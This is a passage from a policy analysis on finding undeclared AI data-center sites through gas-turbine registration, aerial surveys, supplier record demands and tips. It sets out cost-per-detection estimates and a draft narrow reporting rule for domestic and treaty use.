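A register of on-site generators would require owners to report the rating and address of each turbine or large engine. The Energy Information Administration already surveys American power plants of 1 MW or more each year, but only those connected to the grid. Congress could drop that condition and require owners to give notice within, say, 30 days of moving a machine. FERC and NERC are already setting up registration of large loads, so it would cost an AI authority little beyond access to the files. That register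 would be more useful if it recorded each site's tenant as well as its landlord.

Routine aerial surveys could photograph industrial sites, as the Southern Environmental Law Center did in Memphis. At an assumed $5,000 per visit, photographing 1,000 sites once a year would cost $5 million. A treaty body would need permission to fly. From 2002, the Open Skies Treaty let members fly over one another's territory with agreed cameras, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

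An authority could make legal demands for records once it suspects a site. American banking is a good model here too. Police agencies can ask FinCEN to send a list of suspects to financial firms, which search their records for matching accounts and transactions. In the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, 1,065 requests named 6,883 subjects and went to 13,887 firms, which sent back 64,259 matches, or about nine per subject. An authority with one suspicious foundry could ask every equipment supplier whether it had sold anything to that address or payer. It wouldn't need to know which suppliers to ask, but it would need a law that made them keep their records for several years.

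Voluntary tips cost the least, and one good tip could be more useful than a year of chiller invoices, but they are also the least predictable source. In the same year, FinCEN assessed 198 whistleblower tips, complaints and referrals, compared with millions of compulsory reports.

| Substitute | What it finds | Who must cooperate | Cost | Closes the on-site power gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and location records | Chips at any site, if tracking covers them | Chip makers, resellers, owners | High at first, especially for older chips | Not needed if the chips are tracked |
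| Generator registration | Turbines and engines, including rented ones | Machine owners | Low | Mostly |
| Large-load registration | Big grid customers | Utilities, site owners | Low where grid rules already exist | No |
| Aerial surveys | Running turbines and cooling plant | Whoever controls the airspace | About $5 million for 1,000 visits, on the assumption above | Partly, and only where the aircraft goes |
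| Legal demands | Details of suspect sites, and linked sites | Suppliers, after a request | Low | No, without a first lead |
| Voluntary tips | Whatever somebody notices | One willing person | Low | Occasionally |

Generator registration fills the gap best. At Colossus the rental company owned many of the turbines, so it would have had to register them, and it had no obvious reason to lie for its customer. Registration works less well when a company buys its turbines and doesn't register them. The authority could catch some of these companies by comparing the register with pipeline companies' records of large gas customers and sending an aircraft to any address that appears only in the gas records. Reports from turbine makers would help find owners that both checks miss.

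### The cost of one more site

The price of an extra detection is a simple division:

cost per extra site = yearly cost of the scheme ÷ extra sites found each year

In the earlier example with 20 undeclared sites, reports found 0.6 of a site that the existing sources had missed. Suppose a broad scheme does as well each year, with 20 new undeclared sites and 100,000 supplier reports on everything from turbines to chillers. At $100 an hour and 2 to 21 hours a report, the range in the two bank estimates, filing would cost $20 million to $210 million a year. A hundred analysts at $200,000 each would add $20 million. These figures are hypothetical except for the hours per report, which come from a different industry.

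A scheme limited to large turbines and transformers might need 2,000 reports and ten analysts and cost $2.4 million to $6.2 million in total. It would also find fewer sites. In the earlier figures for 10 MW clusters, a broad rule caught 9 sites and a narrow one caught 2. Applying the same ratio here reduces 0.6 to 0.13.

Suppose that under a treaty the narrow scheme costs another $5 million a year for staff who check foreign addresses. If the existing sources miss two sites in a state that imports its power equipment, the chances used earlier imply that the scheme would find 0.34 of a site on average (2 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6). For a state like China, where the 0.4 falls to 0.03, it would find 0.025.

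| Scheme | Yearly cost | Extra sites a year | Cost per extra site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, all equipment | $40–230 million | 0.6 | $67–383 million |
| Domestic, large turbines and transformers | $2.4–6.2 million | 0.13 | $18–47 million |
| Treaty, state that imports its equipment | $7.4–11.2 million | 0.34 | $22–33 million |
| Treaty, state that makes its own | $7.4–11.2 million | 0.025 | $300–450 million |

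Narrowing the scheme lowers the cost per site found, because it cuts the number of sites by a factor of 4.5 and the total cost by a factor of at least 17. If dealers could file automatically, so that each report took two minutes, filing 100,000 reports would cost about $0.3 million, and almost all of the broad scheme's cost would be for analysts.

The number of new sites matters just as much. If the 20 undeclared sites had appeared over five years, every figure in the last column would be five times higher. The calculation also leaves out some benefits of reporting (deterrence, earlier warning and help with existing cases) and some drawbacks (diplomatic damage and the risk of leaks).

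Whether $18 million is a good price depends partly on what else the authority could buy. It could make the 1,000 flights for about a quarter of that. If the flights found just one extra site every three years, they would cost $15 million per site, slightly less than the cheapest supplier scheme in the table.

### A narrow scheme

Transformers account for most of the reports in the narrow domestic scheme and add little where the authority can read utility files. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 reports concern turbines, that three analysts can handle them, and that the scheme still finds 0.13 of a site. The yearly cost falls to between $0.7 million and $1.4 million, or about $5 million to $11 million per extra site. A domestic design could then be quite short:

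- Makers, importers, rental companies and resellers report each gas turbine or large gas engine within 30 days of delivering it, and again if they move it. The rule also counts smaller machines once deliveries to one address or one payer add up to 10 MW.
- A report gives the serial number, rating, address, date, payer and any guarantor. Orders and reservations stay private.
- The energy regulator holds the file and compares it with permits, grid records and declared clusters. It passes on only the deliveries that match nothing.
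- Suppliers of other equipment keep their sales records for five years and search them when the authority names a suspect.
- The rule expires after three years unless it has found sites that the other sources missed.

Under a treaty, each exporting government could keep its own file of supplier reports, include large transformers in it, and answer questions about particular addresses. Allies would object less to this than to sending every order abroad, and the SWIFT agreement shows that they may accept an arrangement in which each request is checked. But a verifier that could ask only about addresses it already suspected would lose most of its chance of getting a first lead from the reports. The exporting government would have to compare the reports with satellite images of foreign sites itself, and then volunteer what it found, possibly about a good customer.

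Leaving out orders also gives up most of the early warning. To keep it, an authority could ask for order totals by customer and year, without addresses. But customers would resist this more, and the authority could not use the totals to decide where to point a satellite.

The rule would still miss sites that run on fuel cells, an old power station or a disused factory's grid connection. Extending it to fuel cells and batteries would catch some of these sites, but it would also cover more customers who aren't building large AI clusters. Finding a cluster at a disused factory requires a different check, such as the legal demand to suppliers of indoor equipment.

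Critics could also argue that turbines are too far removed from AI. When BIS proposed its 2024 rule, ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) objected that computing power is a poor measure of a model's risk, and megawatts are a poorer one. That objection is stronger against using megawatts to decide which AI developers to regulate than against using them to decide where to send an inspector.

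A reporting scheme would be hard to defend politically if it never found anything or if its costs fell on companies with nothing to hide. The United States recently built a register of company owners that would have helped trace the shell companies that buy equipment or apply for permits. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted about 99% of the entities that had been required to report, and searches of the register by agencies in its pilot generally stayed low through March 2026, according to GAO. A turbine reporting rule would affect far fewer companies, but they include some of the country's largest manufacturers, and their customers include AI companies.
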